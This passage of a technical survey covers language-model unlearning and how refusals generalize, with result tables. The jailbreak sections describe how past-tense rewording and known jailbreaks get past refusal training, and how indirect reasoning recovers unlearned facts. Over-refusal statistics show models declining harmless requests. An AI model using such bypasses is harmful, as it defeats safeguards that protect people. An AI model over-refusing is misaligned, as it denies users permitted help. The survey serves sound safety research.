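| MMUnlearner | 100% / 87% | 100% / 91% | 59% / 99% |
| HFRU | 100% / 99% | 100% / 99.6% | 96% / 99% |

Of the 13 methods, only SLUG was clearly less effective at making the model forget when the question was reworded. But several others, such as SimNPO, stayed effective only because the model could no longer name anyone, including the people it was supposed to remember.

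The yes-or-no question exposed more failures. After RAZOR, the model rarely named the forgotten celebrities, but it still confirmed their identity 93% of the time when the question supplied the name. Some of these confirmations may not reflect recognition, because a model that always said yes would get 0% in the first position and 100% in the second. HFRU, which retrains only the part of the model that processes images, did well on every kind of question. The same research group developed HFRU and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

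### A gate outside the model

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and checks each question before the model answers. The check uses an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings are close together. With a multilingual embedding model, a question and its translation should also be close, so the check covers both paraphrases and translations by design.

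Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, built a gate of this kind. It clusters the forget set by topic, stores each cluster's center, and has a language model write a short rule describing the topic. The gate then measures each question's distance from the nearest centers. If the question is far away, the model answers normally. If it is close, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse, which prevents some refusals of harmless questions.

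They compared ICCU with a simpler filter, a linear classifier trained to recognize forget-set questions from a language model's vectors. The results below are for a forget set containing 10% of TOFU.

| Questions | Forget set refused by ICCU | Forget set refused by the classifier | Retain set refused by ICCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 100% | under 1% |
| Reworded | 94% | 92% | 1% |
| French | 94% | 49% | 2% |
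| Portuguese | 93% | 12% | 1% |
| Russian | 95% | 11% | 5% |

The classifier handled new wordings well but failed in new languages, while ICCU's performance hardly changed. Its spillover was higher for Russian. With a smaller forget set of 1%, the spillover rose further, and it refused 12% of harmless Russian questions.

ICCU's coverage comes from its embedding model, much as HGSS's came from WordNet. French, Portuguese and Russian have plenty of training text, but The Tensor also includes languages such as Kamba, for which an embedding model may have had very little. A gate can miss a question in such a language even if the language model understands it.

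A gate can also do less harm to a model's other abilities. Pan and Wang tested Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where random guessing would score about 25%. RMU cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 46%, but also lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 75% to 60%. With ICCU, the biology score fell to 27% and the general knowledge score only to 73%.

However, a model can refuse to answer without losing the knowledge. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) compared two responses to the same gate. One told the model to refuse, and the other altered its internal vectors while it answered. On a forgetting score that depends on the probability of the correct answers, refusal scored only 0.13, while altering the vectors scored 0.68. Residual access also depends on that probability, so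 a refusing gate would score poorly on it even if users never saw a forbidden answer.

Both kinds of gate leave the facts in the weights, so they suit only models that users reach through the developer's own system, as with prompt editing for image models. Even then, a gate that checks how similar each question is to the forgotten material may not stop a user who asks for other facts and works out the answer from them.

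## Unlearned facts reached by inference

Suppose a developer wants a model to lose fact C, but the model can work it out from facts A and B. The better a model is at combining what it knows, the more facts it can recover this way, so strong compositional generalization limits what unlearning can achieve. The developer has three options:

- remove A or B as well
- take away the model's ability to reason
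- teach the model an exception, so that it reasons normally except from A and B to C

Removing a model's ability to reason would make it useless for most purposes. A narrower option is to train it not to combine two particular facts, A and B, but neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and this exception is not simple. Training might produce a shallow block that fails on a new wording, or it might damage reasoning more widely. Even if the exception worked perfectly, a user could ask for A and B in separate questions and draw the conclusion without the model's help. Only removing A or B prevents this, and the developer then loses a fact worth keeping.

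This argument is about facts with many connections. A private person's phone number can be inferred from almost no other facts, so a developer can remove it without affecting other knowledge. The same is true of other rare facts, and of clusters of facts with few links to facts outside them.

### Which facts have to go

The researchers who introduced deep unlearning in 2024 defined it using rules of deduction. As an example, suppose a model knows six facts about an invented family, and the developer wants to remove the first:

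1. Ben and Cleo are siblings.
2. Ada is Ben's mother.
3. Ada is Cleo's mother.
4. Dev is Ben's father.
5. Dev is Cleo's father.
6. Ada and Dev are married.

Three rules apply in this family. People with the same mother are siblings, people with the same father are siblings, and a mother's husband is the father of her children.

The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set plus everything that can be derived from it by repeatedly applying a given set of rules. A removal deeply unlearns a fact if that fact is outside the deductive closure of the facts that remain.

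| Facts removed | What happens | Deeply unlearned? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 follows from 2 and 3, and also from 4 and 5 | no |
| 1, 2 | 1 still follows from 4 and 5 | no |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 no longer follows | yes |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 follows from 3 and 6, then 1 follows from 4 and 5 | no |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 no longer follows | yes |

A minimal deep unlearning set stops the model from inferring the target fact, but would no longer do so if the developer restored any of the set's facts. The minimal sets for this family are {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 4, 6}. The two smallest make the model forget who one sibling's parents are.

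To score a method, the researchers find the minimal set that best matches what the model lost. Recall is the share of that set that the model lost, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. A model that lost only facts 1 and 2 would have a recall of 2/3 and an accuracy of 100%, but it could still deduce that Ben and Cleo are siblings. The target still follows from the remaining facts whenever recall is below 100%.

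The 2024 experiments used a more lenient standard of 80% for both measures. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B, after teaching the models about a large invented family. Each method had to remove 55 family relationships, one at a time. Averaged over the 55 facts, no method reached 80% on both measures. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, did best. At a recall of at least 80%, it kept only 77% of the other facts in Llama 2 7B. Most of the damage was to other family relationships. In both Llama models, gradient ascent kept only about 60% of them, compared with more than 80% of biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs.

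Gradient ascent removed the target alone with little loss of accuracy. Deep unlearning is much harder because removing a single relationship can require removing more than ten other facts. Eval-DU, the benchmark that grew out of this work, has 700 facts about 100 invented people and 48 rules for deducing some facts from others.

Three of the four methods did better on the two Llama models than on the two smaller ones, which complicates the argument that better reasoning makes unlearning harder. The researchers suggest that larger models better capture how facts are related, which may help a removal spread from the target to the facts that support it. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current models.

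### Removing one link in a chain

Inference also matters when the developer removes a premise instead of a conclusion. If a model has unlearned who runs Tesla, it should no longer be able to say where Tesla's CEO was born. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this with multi-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They unlearned 5% of the single facts and measured how often they could still extract the right answer. The results below are for negative preference optimization (NPO), a forerunner of SimNPO, with extra training on the retain set.

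| Model | Removed facts, asked directly | Multi-hop questions that need a removed fact | Multi-hop questions about retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 67% | 90% | 95% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, before | 89% | 81% | 82% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, after | 37% | 89% | 90% |

Most of Llama's multi-hop answers survived unlearning, as expected, since unlearning was only partial even on direct questions. Phi is a clearer case because it lost more than half of the targeted facts when asked directly but got better at multi-hop questions that depended on them, probably due to the extra training.

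The last column is a control for general forgetting. When Choi and colleagues increased the forget set to 10% of the facts, scores fell further on multi-hop questions that needed removed facts. But scores on the control questions fell by a similar amount, so the model was probably losing knowledge in general.

A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model used the removed fact. One question was which continent the rugby team Castres Olympique's home country is in. Before any unlearning, Llama placed the team in the United Kingdom instead of France but still answered "Europe".

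The proposed remedy, MUNCH, splits a multi-hop question into simple ones and has the original model answer each. If the unlearned model assigns a very low probability to any of those answers, the system declines the whole question. For Llama unlearned with gradient ascent, this cut successful extraction from 88% to 7% on questions that needed removed facts, but also from 93% to 81% on the control questions. MUNCH comes close to the third option, an exception for particular inferences, but it works outside the weights and requires the developer to keep running the original model, which still contains the removed facts.

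### Other routes to the same fact

Chains are only one way to reach a fact indirectly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that tests which ignore connections between facts tend to overestimate how well unlearning works. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark built around six kinds of reasoning. The invented examples below assume that the model has unlearned that Lena is a nurse.

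| Reasoning | Example question |
|---|---|
| Chain | In what kind of building do people with Lena's job usually work? |
| Backward | Everyone with Lena's job has a license, and Omar has none. Which job can't Omar have? |
| Elimination | Lena has one of the clinic's three jobs but is neither the doctor nor the cook. What is Lena's job? |
| Alias | What is the job of Tom's wife? (Tom's wife is Lena.) |
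| Rule | Nurses at the clinic wear blue and doctors wear green. What color does Lena wear? |
| Shared property | What do Lena and Maria have in common? |

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 500 questions of each kind from Wikidata facts and a smaller set from the Harry Potter books. They instructed it not to mention the removed fact. Another model then broke each question back into single facts to check that the question required them.

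They tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Their main measure is

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, forget quality is 75%. It is negative if accuracy rises. This measure differs from the "forget quality" that Asif and Amiri used for reworded questions. The table gives the results for Llama in percent.

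| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Alias | Shared property | Backward | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 14.6 | 78.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 10.6 | 81.3 |
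| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | −43.9 | 71.0 |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. It scored 63.5 on chains but only 27.6 on backward questions, so a developer who tested only chains would have greatly overestimated how well it removed the facts. Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors all did poorly on elimination questions, scoring 35 or lower in all three models.

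But indirect questions were not always better at getting around unlearning. Of the 108 scores for indirect questions across all three models, 62 are lower than the same method's score on direct questions, 45 are higher and one is the same. With RMU on Llama, for example, forget quality was 22 on direct questions but more than 80 on three of the indirect kinds.

A higher score on indirect questions need not mean that the model has lost more of the removed facts. Unlearning may instead have damaged its ability to reason or another fact that the question requires. Asking the same six kinds of question about retained facts would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose accuracy on backward questions falls from 80% to 20% for removed facts and from 80% to 30% for retained ones. Most of the fall is then not specific to the removed facts. A tester could also put the necessary facts in the prompt,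 and if the model still gets the answer wrong, its reasoning is at fault.

Qian and colleagues checked reasoning only with a general test, BIG-Bench Hard. When applied to the Wikidata questions, PALU halved Llama's score on this test, while RMU left it at 99% of the original. Lost reasoning could therefore plausibly explain some of PALU's high scores but is less likely to explain RMU's, although a general test might miss damage to a particular kind of inference.

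Some scores were negative, which means that accuracy rose after unlearning. With attention shifting, which scored −54.8 on rule questions, it rose by more than half. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the original model must have answered fewer than 65% of these questions correctly. The increase may have occurred because unlearning changed how the model responds to such questions as well as what it knows.

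Guessing also makes the columns hard to compare. If a model that never knew the facts could guess 30% of the answers to one kind of question correctly, and the original model got 90% right, complete forgetting would give a forget quality of only 67%. Residual access avoids this problem, but it requires a comparison model that is expensive to train when the facts come from the real world.

Qian and colleagues also tried to restore the removed facts without giving the model new information. They often succeeded, and they usually recovered a larger share of the answers to indirect questions than to direct ones. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), tests of this kind can mislead in either direction, and testers should add as little information as possible. This applies to indirect questions too, because a long question can contain clues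 to its answer.

### Cutting the supporting paths

If removing supporting facts is the only complete solution, the developer needs to know which ones to remove. Wang and colleagues developed a method called DUMIC that chooses them in three steps:

1. **Search.** Starting from one person in the target fact, DUMIC repeatedly asks the model for related people and things until it reaches the other person. It also uses a tool that reads the model's middle layers to find names that the model represents internally but leaves out of its answers.
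2. **Select.** A language model checks whether the facts along each path really imply the target. DUMIC then drops paths containing facts that the model doesn't confidently know.
3. **Sever.** DUMIC gives each remaining fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, then finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path. The developer unlearns these facts along with the target, using any ordinary method.

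In the family example, suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in fact 2, 0.6 in fact 3, 0.7 in fact 4, 0.8 in fact 5 and 0.5 in fact 6. Removing facts 3 and 5 is then the best choice, because their confidences add up to 1.4, less than for any other minimal set. But if the search misses the marriage, removing facts 3 and 4 looks better, with a total of 1.3. That removal would fail, because fact 4 follows from Ada being Ben's mother and Dev's wife, and Dev is still Cleo's father.

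In Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), searching the middle layers increased the number of valid paths found from 828 to 1,376, and the share of targets with at least one path from 76% to 93%. A search of a separate map of the novels' facts found 2,794 paths, so DUMIC still missed many.

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels, chosen because they had the most supporting paths. They compared removing only these target facts, the targets plus the supporting facts DUMIC selected, and the targets plus every supporting fact found. For Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters), that meant unlearning 100, 236 and 616 facts. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, the path's score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in its weakest fact. In the table, "NPO + retain" means NPO with training on a retain set.

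| Model and method | Facts removed | Path-breaking score | Answers unchanged on nearby facts | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NPO + retain | targets only | 56% | 95% | 88% |
| | DUMIC | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| | all supporting facts | 95% | 61% | 88% |
| Gemma, NPO + retain | targets only | 39% | 93% | 78% |
| | DUMIC | 58% | 84% | 74% |
| | all supporting facts | over 99% | 20% | 66% |
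| Gemma, gradient ascent | targets only | 55% | 89% | 74% |
| | DUMIC | 69% | 91% | 70% |
| | all supporting facts | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows the second option in practice. Gradient ascent on all the supporting facts broke every path, but the model could no longer pass the reasoning test. DUMIC avoided this problem and scored higher on path-breaking than target-only removal for all five unlearning methods on both models.

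Part of the gain came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues expanded Qwen's target-only forget set to 236 examples, the score for NPO with a retain set rose from 56% to 72%, about halfway to DUMIC's 88%. For the other four methods, the extra examples accounted for between a third and three quarters of the gain. With forget sets of equal size, DUMIC still broke more paths with every method, but it also changed more answers about nearby facts.

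Averaged over the five methods, DUMIC's score on Qwen fell from 99% for 50 targets to 92% for 100 and 73% for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found fewer of the supporting paths for the extra targets. The training method also matters. With LoRA, which trains small added modules instead of all the weights, removing only the targets gave scores between −64% and 11%, so the supporting facts survived or even became stronger. DUMIC raised these scores to between −5% and 79%.

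The path-breaking score comes from multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model, or a person using it, can still work out the target fact.

### Whether every inferable fact should go

Under the usual definition of unlearning, a model that can still infer a removed fact hasn't failed to unlearn it. A model trained without the statement that Ben and Cleo are siblings would still learn who their parents are and could deduce that they are siblings, so an unlearned model may do the same. Deep unlearning, which also aims to prevent the deduction, is a stronger goal, and a developer needs a reason to accept its drawbacks.

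Whether to remove the supporting facts depends partly on who else needs them. If Ada and Dev are public figures, removing facts about their children makes the model worse at answering ordinary questions, and anyone can still find the information elsewhere. But suppose a private person's home address can be inferred from two obscure details, such as the name of a street and a description of the only blue house on it. Removing one of those details protects the person and barely affects other users.

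Dangerous knowledge is harder to protect from inference because the premises are often general science that doctors and chemists need, so removing them would do a lot of harm. If they are left in, protection depends on the inference being difficult, and it weakens as models get better at reasoning, even if the removed facts stay removed.

Choi and colleagues warn that trying to remove all multi-hop knowledge through training could be catastrophic, because all knowledge might be connected if the chains are long enough. They don't say how many hops a removal should cover. Wang and colleagues' definition gives the developer some control by specifying which paths the removal must break and how much confidence may remain in each. For example, a developer could require the removal to break all paths of two or three hops and accept the risk from longer ones. Where the premises are too useful to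 lose, the developer can instead train the model to decline requests for the conclusion.

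## Refusals tested on unseen wordings, subtopics and combinations

Refusal training works only when the model recognizes a request as one it should decline. Testing how far this recognition extends is hard with requests about weapons or hate speech, because developers have already trained most released models to refuse them. If a model declines an unfamiliar wording, the refusal could come from the technique under test or from that earlier training.

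### Harmless topics and their subtopics

Vasisht and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless topics. Their SELECT benchmark has 394 single concepts from YAGO, a database that sorts things into kinds, from broad ones such as "places" to individual rivers. It also has 156 combinations, such as "books about people". GPT-4o wrote the questions, and nearly 15,000 of them make up the test.

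They compared five techniques:

- Zero-shot prompting instructs the model to decline questions about the concept.
- Few-shot prompting adds six worked examples and has the model reason before it answers.
- Activation steering compares the model's internal vector for each question with a direction that represents the concept. If the two are similar enough, it adds another vector that makes the model refuse.
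- Fine-tuning trains the model on refusals mixed with ordinary answers.
- Fine-tuning with DPO (direct preference optimization) then trains the model further on pairs of responses, so that it learns to prefer the right one in each pair.

The table averages results over six models for prompting but over four for the other techniques, because Vasisht and colleagues could not apply those to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

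| Technique | Target refused | Descendants refused | Siblings and ancestors answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 74% | 51% | 85% |
| Few-shot prompting | 94% | 73% | 75% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 63% | 46% | 85% |

Averaged over the five techniques, refusals were 19 percentage points less common for subtopics than for the target concept. Fine-tuning seems to generalize best, with a drop of only 7 points, but half of the questions in its refusal examples were about subtopics. Two of the six few-shot examples were also about subtopics, as were five of the 20 questions used to find the concept's direction for steering. These figures therefore show how well refusals extend to subtopics when the developer supplies examples of some of them.

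Only zero-shot prompting had no such examples, and it lost almost a third of its refusals. Results varied widely between models. Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell from 97% to 88%, while GPT-4o's fell from 98% to 69%. The instruction's wording is unlikely to explain the lost refusals, because it told models to answer normally only when a question was unrelated to the concept, and a question about the Nile is clearly related to rivers.

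A model might also answer questions about the Nile because it doesn't know that the Nile is a river. To check, Vasisht and colleagues asked the models whether each concept was a kind or instance of the one above it. Only about 35% of the failures involved a relation that the model got wrong, so in most cases it knew the relation and answered anyway. For Llama 3.1, refusals under prompting and steering were also 20% to 60% less common for concepts five levels below the target than for those one level below. After fine-tuning, refusal rates stayed level or rose with distance from the target.

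Good coverage of subtopics did not make the refusals robust to deliberate attacks. In a small test on 30 concepts with Llama 3.1, the refusal rate after fine-tuning fell from about 80% to below 1% in the worst case across ten known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Few-shot prompting did best, falling from 97% to 67%.

### Forbidden combinations and their neighbors

SELECT tests 156 combinations of concepts, which cover cases where a developer objects to a combination but not to its parts. The refusal rate for the target was on average only 3.4 points lower than for single concepts. The refusal rate for descendants, such as "novels about sportspeople" when the target was "books about people", was about 9 points higher.

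| Technique | Target refused | Descendants refused | Siblings and ancestors answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 70% | 59% | 70% |
| Few-shot prompting | 87% | 74% | 60% |
| Activation steering | 88% | 73% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | 83% | 90% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 61% | 60% | 69% |

The main failure was spillover. Models answered fewer questions about siblings and ancestors in all 24 pairings of technique and model, with drops of 5 to 29 points. Fine-tuned models covered descendants best but had the worst spillover, refusing more than half of the neighboring questions. A developer who tested only the refusals would have picked fine-tuning.

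The increase may be partly due to a harder test. A combination's sibling can share one of its parts, as "movies about people" does with "books about people", so it may be closer to the target than oceans are to rivers. Some refusals of ancestors may also be correct, since a question about creative works in general could turn out to be about books. But neither problem explains why fine-tuned models refused descendants more often than the target itself. That pattern suggests the models had learned to refuse a broader area than the combination.

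The wording of the refusals used in training also affects spillover. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on one fixed refusal sentence with training on 15 different phrasings, keeping the explanation that followed the same. Models trained on the varied phrasings answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Training on the explanations alone helped even more.

### A change of tense

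In 2024, several leading models answered harmful requests they had otherwise refused when the requests were reworded in the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. As judged by GPT-4, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B.

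These comparisons are uneven because each request got one attempt in its direct form but 20 in the past tense, and a single harmful answer counted as a success. With one past-tense attempt, GPT-4o's rate was 57%, still far above the 1% for direct requests. If every attempt at every request had an independent 57% chance of success, 20 attempts would have worked for nearly all requests. The actual rate was 88%, so GPT-4o refused some requests consistently. The rate after 20 attempts also depended on the judge, with two other judges putting it at 65% and 73%.

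Rewriting the requests in the future tense succeeded less often, at 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about the past as historical, or that their refusal training may have contained more requests about the future than about the past.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They varied the share of refusals in the training data by adding different amounts of ordinary conversation.

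| Refusals in the added training data | Harmful requests answered, past tense | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| no added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This repair is evidence that refusals can generalize to combinations left out of training. The added examples included none of the test requests in the past tense, yet the model learned to refuse them in that tense. A developer may therefore need examples of each new form, but not of every request in that form.

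The repair also increased spillover, and the last column may understate it. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the test does not show whether the repaired model would still answer ordinary questions about history.

Newer models still vary in how often they refuse even direct requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on public sets of prompts. They refused 60% to 98% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the set. A response counted as a refusal only if two judges agreed, so not all the other responses were harmful answers. The models refused less than 3% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They refused 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set, so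 refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones remain common.

These prompts are public, so developers may have trained or tuned their models on similar ones. High refusal rates on them are therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse unfamiliar wordings. Defenses against single techniques can also fail when an attacker combines those techniques, as Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found in a small test of one model in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*.

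### From one kind of harm to another

Refusals can also extend well beyond their training examples. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 92% of test requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples from one category, either harassment or illegal activity. They removed any safety examples that overlapped with one other category, which they held out for testing.

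A larger model wrote the safe responses by criticizing and revising harmful ones according to a constitution, a written list of principles. Del Pinal and colleagues repeated the experiment with four constitutions. Three followed consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (following moral duties) and virtue ethics (acting with good character), and the fourth described an AI that serves humans. The ranges below cover all four.

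| Held-out category | Harmful answers before training | After training on one other category | After training on all main categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 32–44% | 8–14% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 13–29% | 3–24% |

Training on harassment alone therefore eliminated more than half of the harmful answers about chemical and biological topics. These topics are much further from harassment than the Nile is from rivers, which suggests that the model already had some general notion of harm that the examples could activate. But full training did much better in that category, so examples from one category are a poor substitute for examples from all of them.

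The training also affected more than refusals. After training on harassment examples written under the consequentialist constitution, the model endorsed 84% of test statements in the utilitarian set and 32% in the deontological set. With the deontological constitution, the figures were 35% and 96%. Del Pinal and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning selects one of many characters that a model learned to imitate during its original training.

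The best constitution sometimes differed between familiar and unfamiliar categories. Among models trained on all the main categories, the one based on virtue ethics gave the fewest harmful answers overall, at 4%. Among those trained only on harassment, the consequentialist one gave the fewest, at 19%. The safety test contained only harmful requests, so these results do not show how much of the improvement came from refusing too much in general.

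Some evidence also points to transfer between languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages. They suggest this happens because models' representations are similar across languages but differ across tenses. However, they list languages with little training data among the known gaps in refusal training.

### Training models to reason about a rule

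Instead of showing a model only which requests to refuse, a developer can train it to work out whether a written rule applies. OpenAI introduced a method of this kind called deliberative alignment. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe it in these steps:

1. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests and labels each with a safety category.
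2. A capable reasoning model receives each request together with the rules for its category, and writes out its reasoning and a response.
3. Another model scores the results, and the developer discards the bad ones.
4. The developer deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the final model on the requests, reasoning and responses. The model therefore has to learn to recall the relevant rule by itself.
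5. The developer often continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards safe and useful responses.

Suppose the rule is to decline questions about cars. In ordinary refusal training, the model might see a question about a hatchback followed by a refusal. Here it would also see an explanation that a hatchback is a car, so the rule applies. If it learns to reason this way, it could apply the rule to a station wagon without having seen any examples of one.

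OpenAI reported large improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests for the o1 models, which it had trained to reason about its policies. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that 20 past-tense attempts raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 78% for o1-preview and from 3% to 84% for o1-mini. Many of these answers were more general than those from earlier models and less useful to an attacker. When the attack succeeded, summaries of the models' reasoning showed that they had recognized the request might be harmful but often misjudged whether the rule applied, answering because the request concerned the past.

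*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method called COCA (concept concentration), which trains a model to list the concepts in a request, check whether any are unsafe, and only then respond. GPT-4o rewrote the training responses in this format. Yang and colleagues then trained models on either the original or the rewritten responses using LoFiT, which adds learned vectors inside the model and leaves most of the weights unchanged.

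The test used six kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average jailbreak success rate was 44.9% after training on the original responses and 10.4% after training on the rewritten ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 40.0% and 16.9%. Qwen's refusals of 250 safe prompts also fell, from 33% to 21%, so its lower jailbreak rate did not come from refusing more prompts in general.

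The concepts had to be specific. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with one general label, such as "violation of ethical guidelines", for every harmful request, all six kinds of jailbreak succeeded more often, one by about 35 points.

These gains look smaller against stronger baselines. Meta's safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B had an average jailbreak rate of 17.7%, compared with 10.4% for COCA and 44.9% for the baseline in the main comparison. Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal vectors when it processes harmful content, had a rate of 7.8% without any written reasoning, and adding COCA lowered this only to 7.0%. But circuit breakers can make a model produce nonsense instead of a clear refusal.

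Yang and colleagues motivate COCA with a theorem stating that any edit that fully removes a concept must distort a model's vectors more than replacing them all with their average. The theorem can't hold as stated, because if one coordinate encodes whether a request is harmful and another independently encodes its language, setting only the first to a constant removes the concept but preserves the language information. The experimental results do not depend on the theorem.

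### How much the reasoning contributes

Whether a model refuses may be determined before it writes any reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal vector at the first word of its reasoning. The classifier's accuracy, averaged equally over refusals and answers, was 76% to 88%, while the first word itself predicted almost nothing.

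Ri and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at different points, generated several responses from each, and found that the outcome was mostly settled after the first fifth. Only 15% to 34% of the reasoning texts ever switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward an answer, and 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final response.

They also compared each model with its reasoning turned on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three answered more of both, while the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, refused more of both.

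Training on safety reasoning had larger effects, but it too mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The table shows the results of STAR-1, which uses 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. The rates are higher than in ordinary use because Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 87% | 6% |
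| Qwen3-8B, after STAR-1 | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, before | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, after STAR-1 | 72% | 15% |

Even if a model decides early whether to refuse and the reasoning it then writes changes nothing, training on reasoning might still widen coverage by teaching the model to recognize disguised requests immediately. A developer could test this by training one model on reasoning and another on plain refusals, then comparing them on new forms with reasoning switched off. A model can also reasonably decide quickly when a request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Reasoning would matter most for unfamiliar or ambiguous requests, and averages over a broad set of prompts could hide its effect on those.

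Pathmanathan and Huang found that deliberative alignment can also leave a model's earlier behavior partly in place. They used seven reasoning models to train six smaller ones with up to 14 billion parameters. A larger teacher model did not always produce a safer student. When a trained model gave a harmful answer, it often answered the same request safely on another try. For many of these requests, most of the model's eight responses were safe.

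Pathmanathan and Huang compared the model's internal vectors before and after safety training, and also found that the vectors were more similar for harmful responses. When they generated eight responses and chose the one with the least similar vectors, harmful answers fell by 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks. Scores fell by about 8% on a math test and 11% on a knowledge test, though they describe the loss of general ability as minimal.

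This inconsistency matters because users can repeat a request, and a test that takes one response per prompt would miss harmful answers that appear only on later tries.

### Several rules at once

Some developers need different refusals for different users. A service might block alcohol for children and betting in certain countries, so the two rules have to work together for a child in one of those countries. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, unrelated to the image eraser of the same name.

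The MOSAIC experiments used requests about addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex that ordinary models answer by default. For each category, MOSAIC learns a few vectors, called control tokens, that make the model refuse requests in that category. It places the tokens for all active categories before the user's request and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The difficulty is that *K* categories have 2^*K* − 1 possible sets of active rules. MOSAIC groups these sets by how many rules they contain, gives each group a fixed number of training examples, and splits those examples equally among the group's sets. For example, with five categories and 500 examples of requests to refuse per group, the split would be as follows.

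| Active rules | Possible sets | Examples per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 500 |

Ten categories form 1,023 possible sets, so giving each set 100 examples would take 102,300 examples. Using 1,000 examples for each set size reduces the total to 10,000, but leaves only about four for each of the 252 sets of five. With so few examples per set, the method relies on the tokens generalizing between sets.

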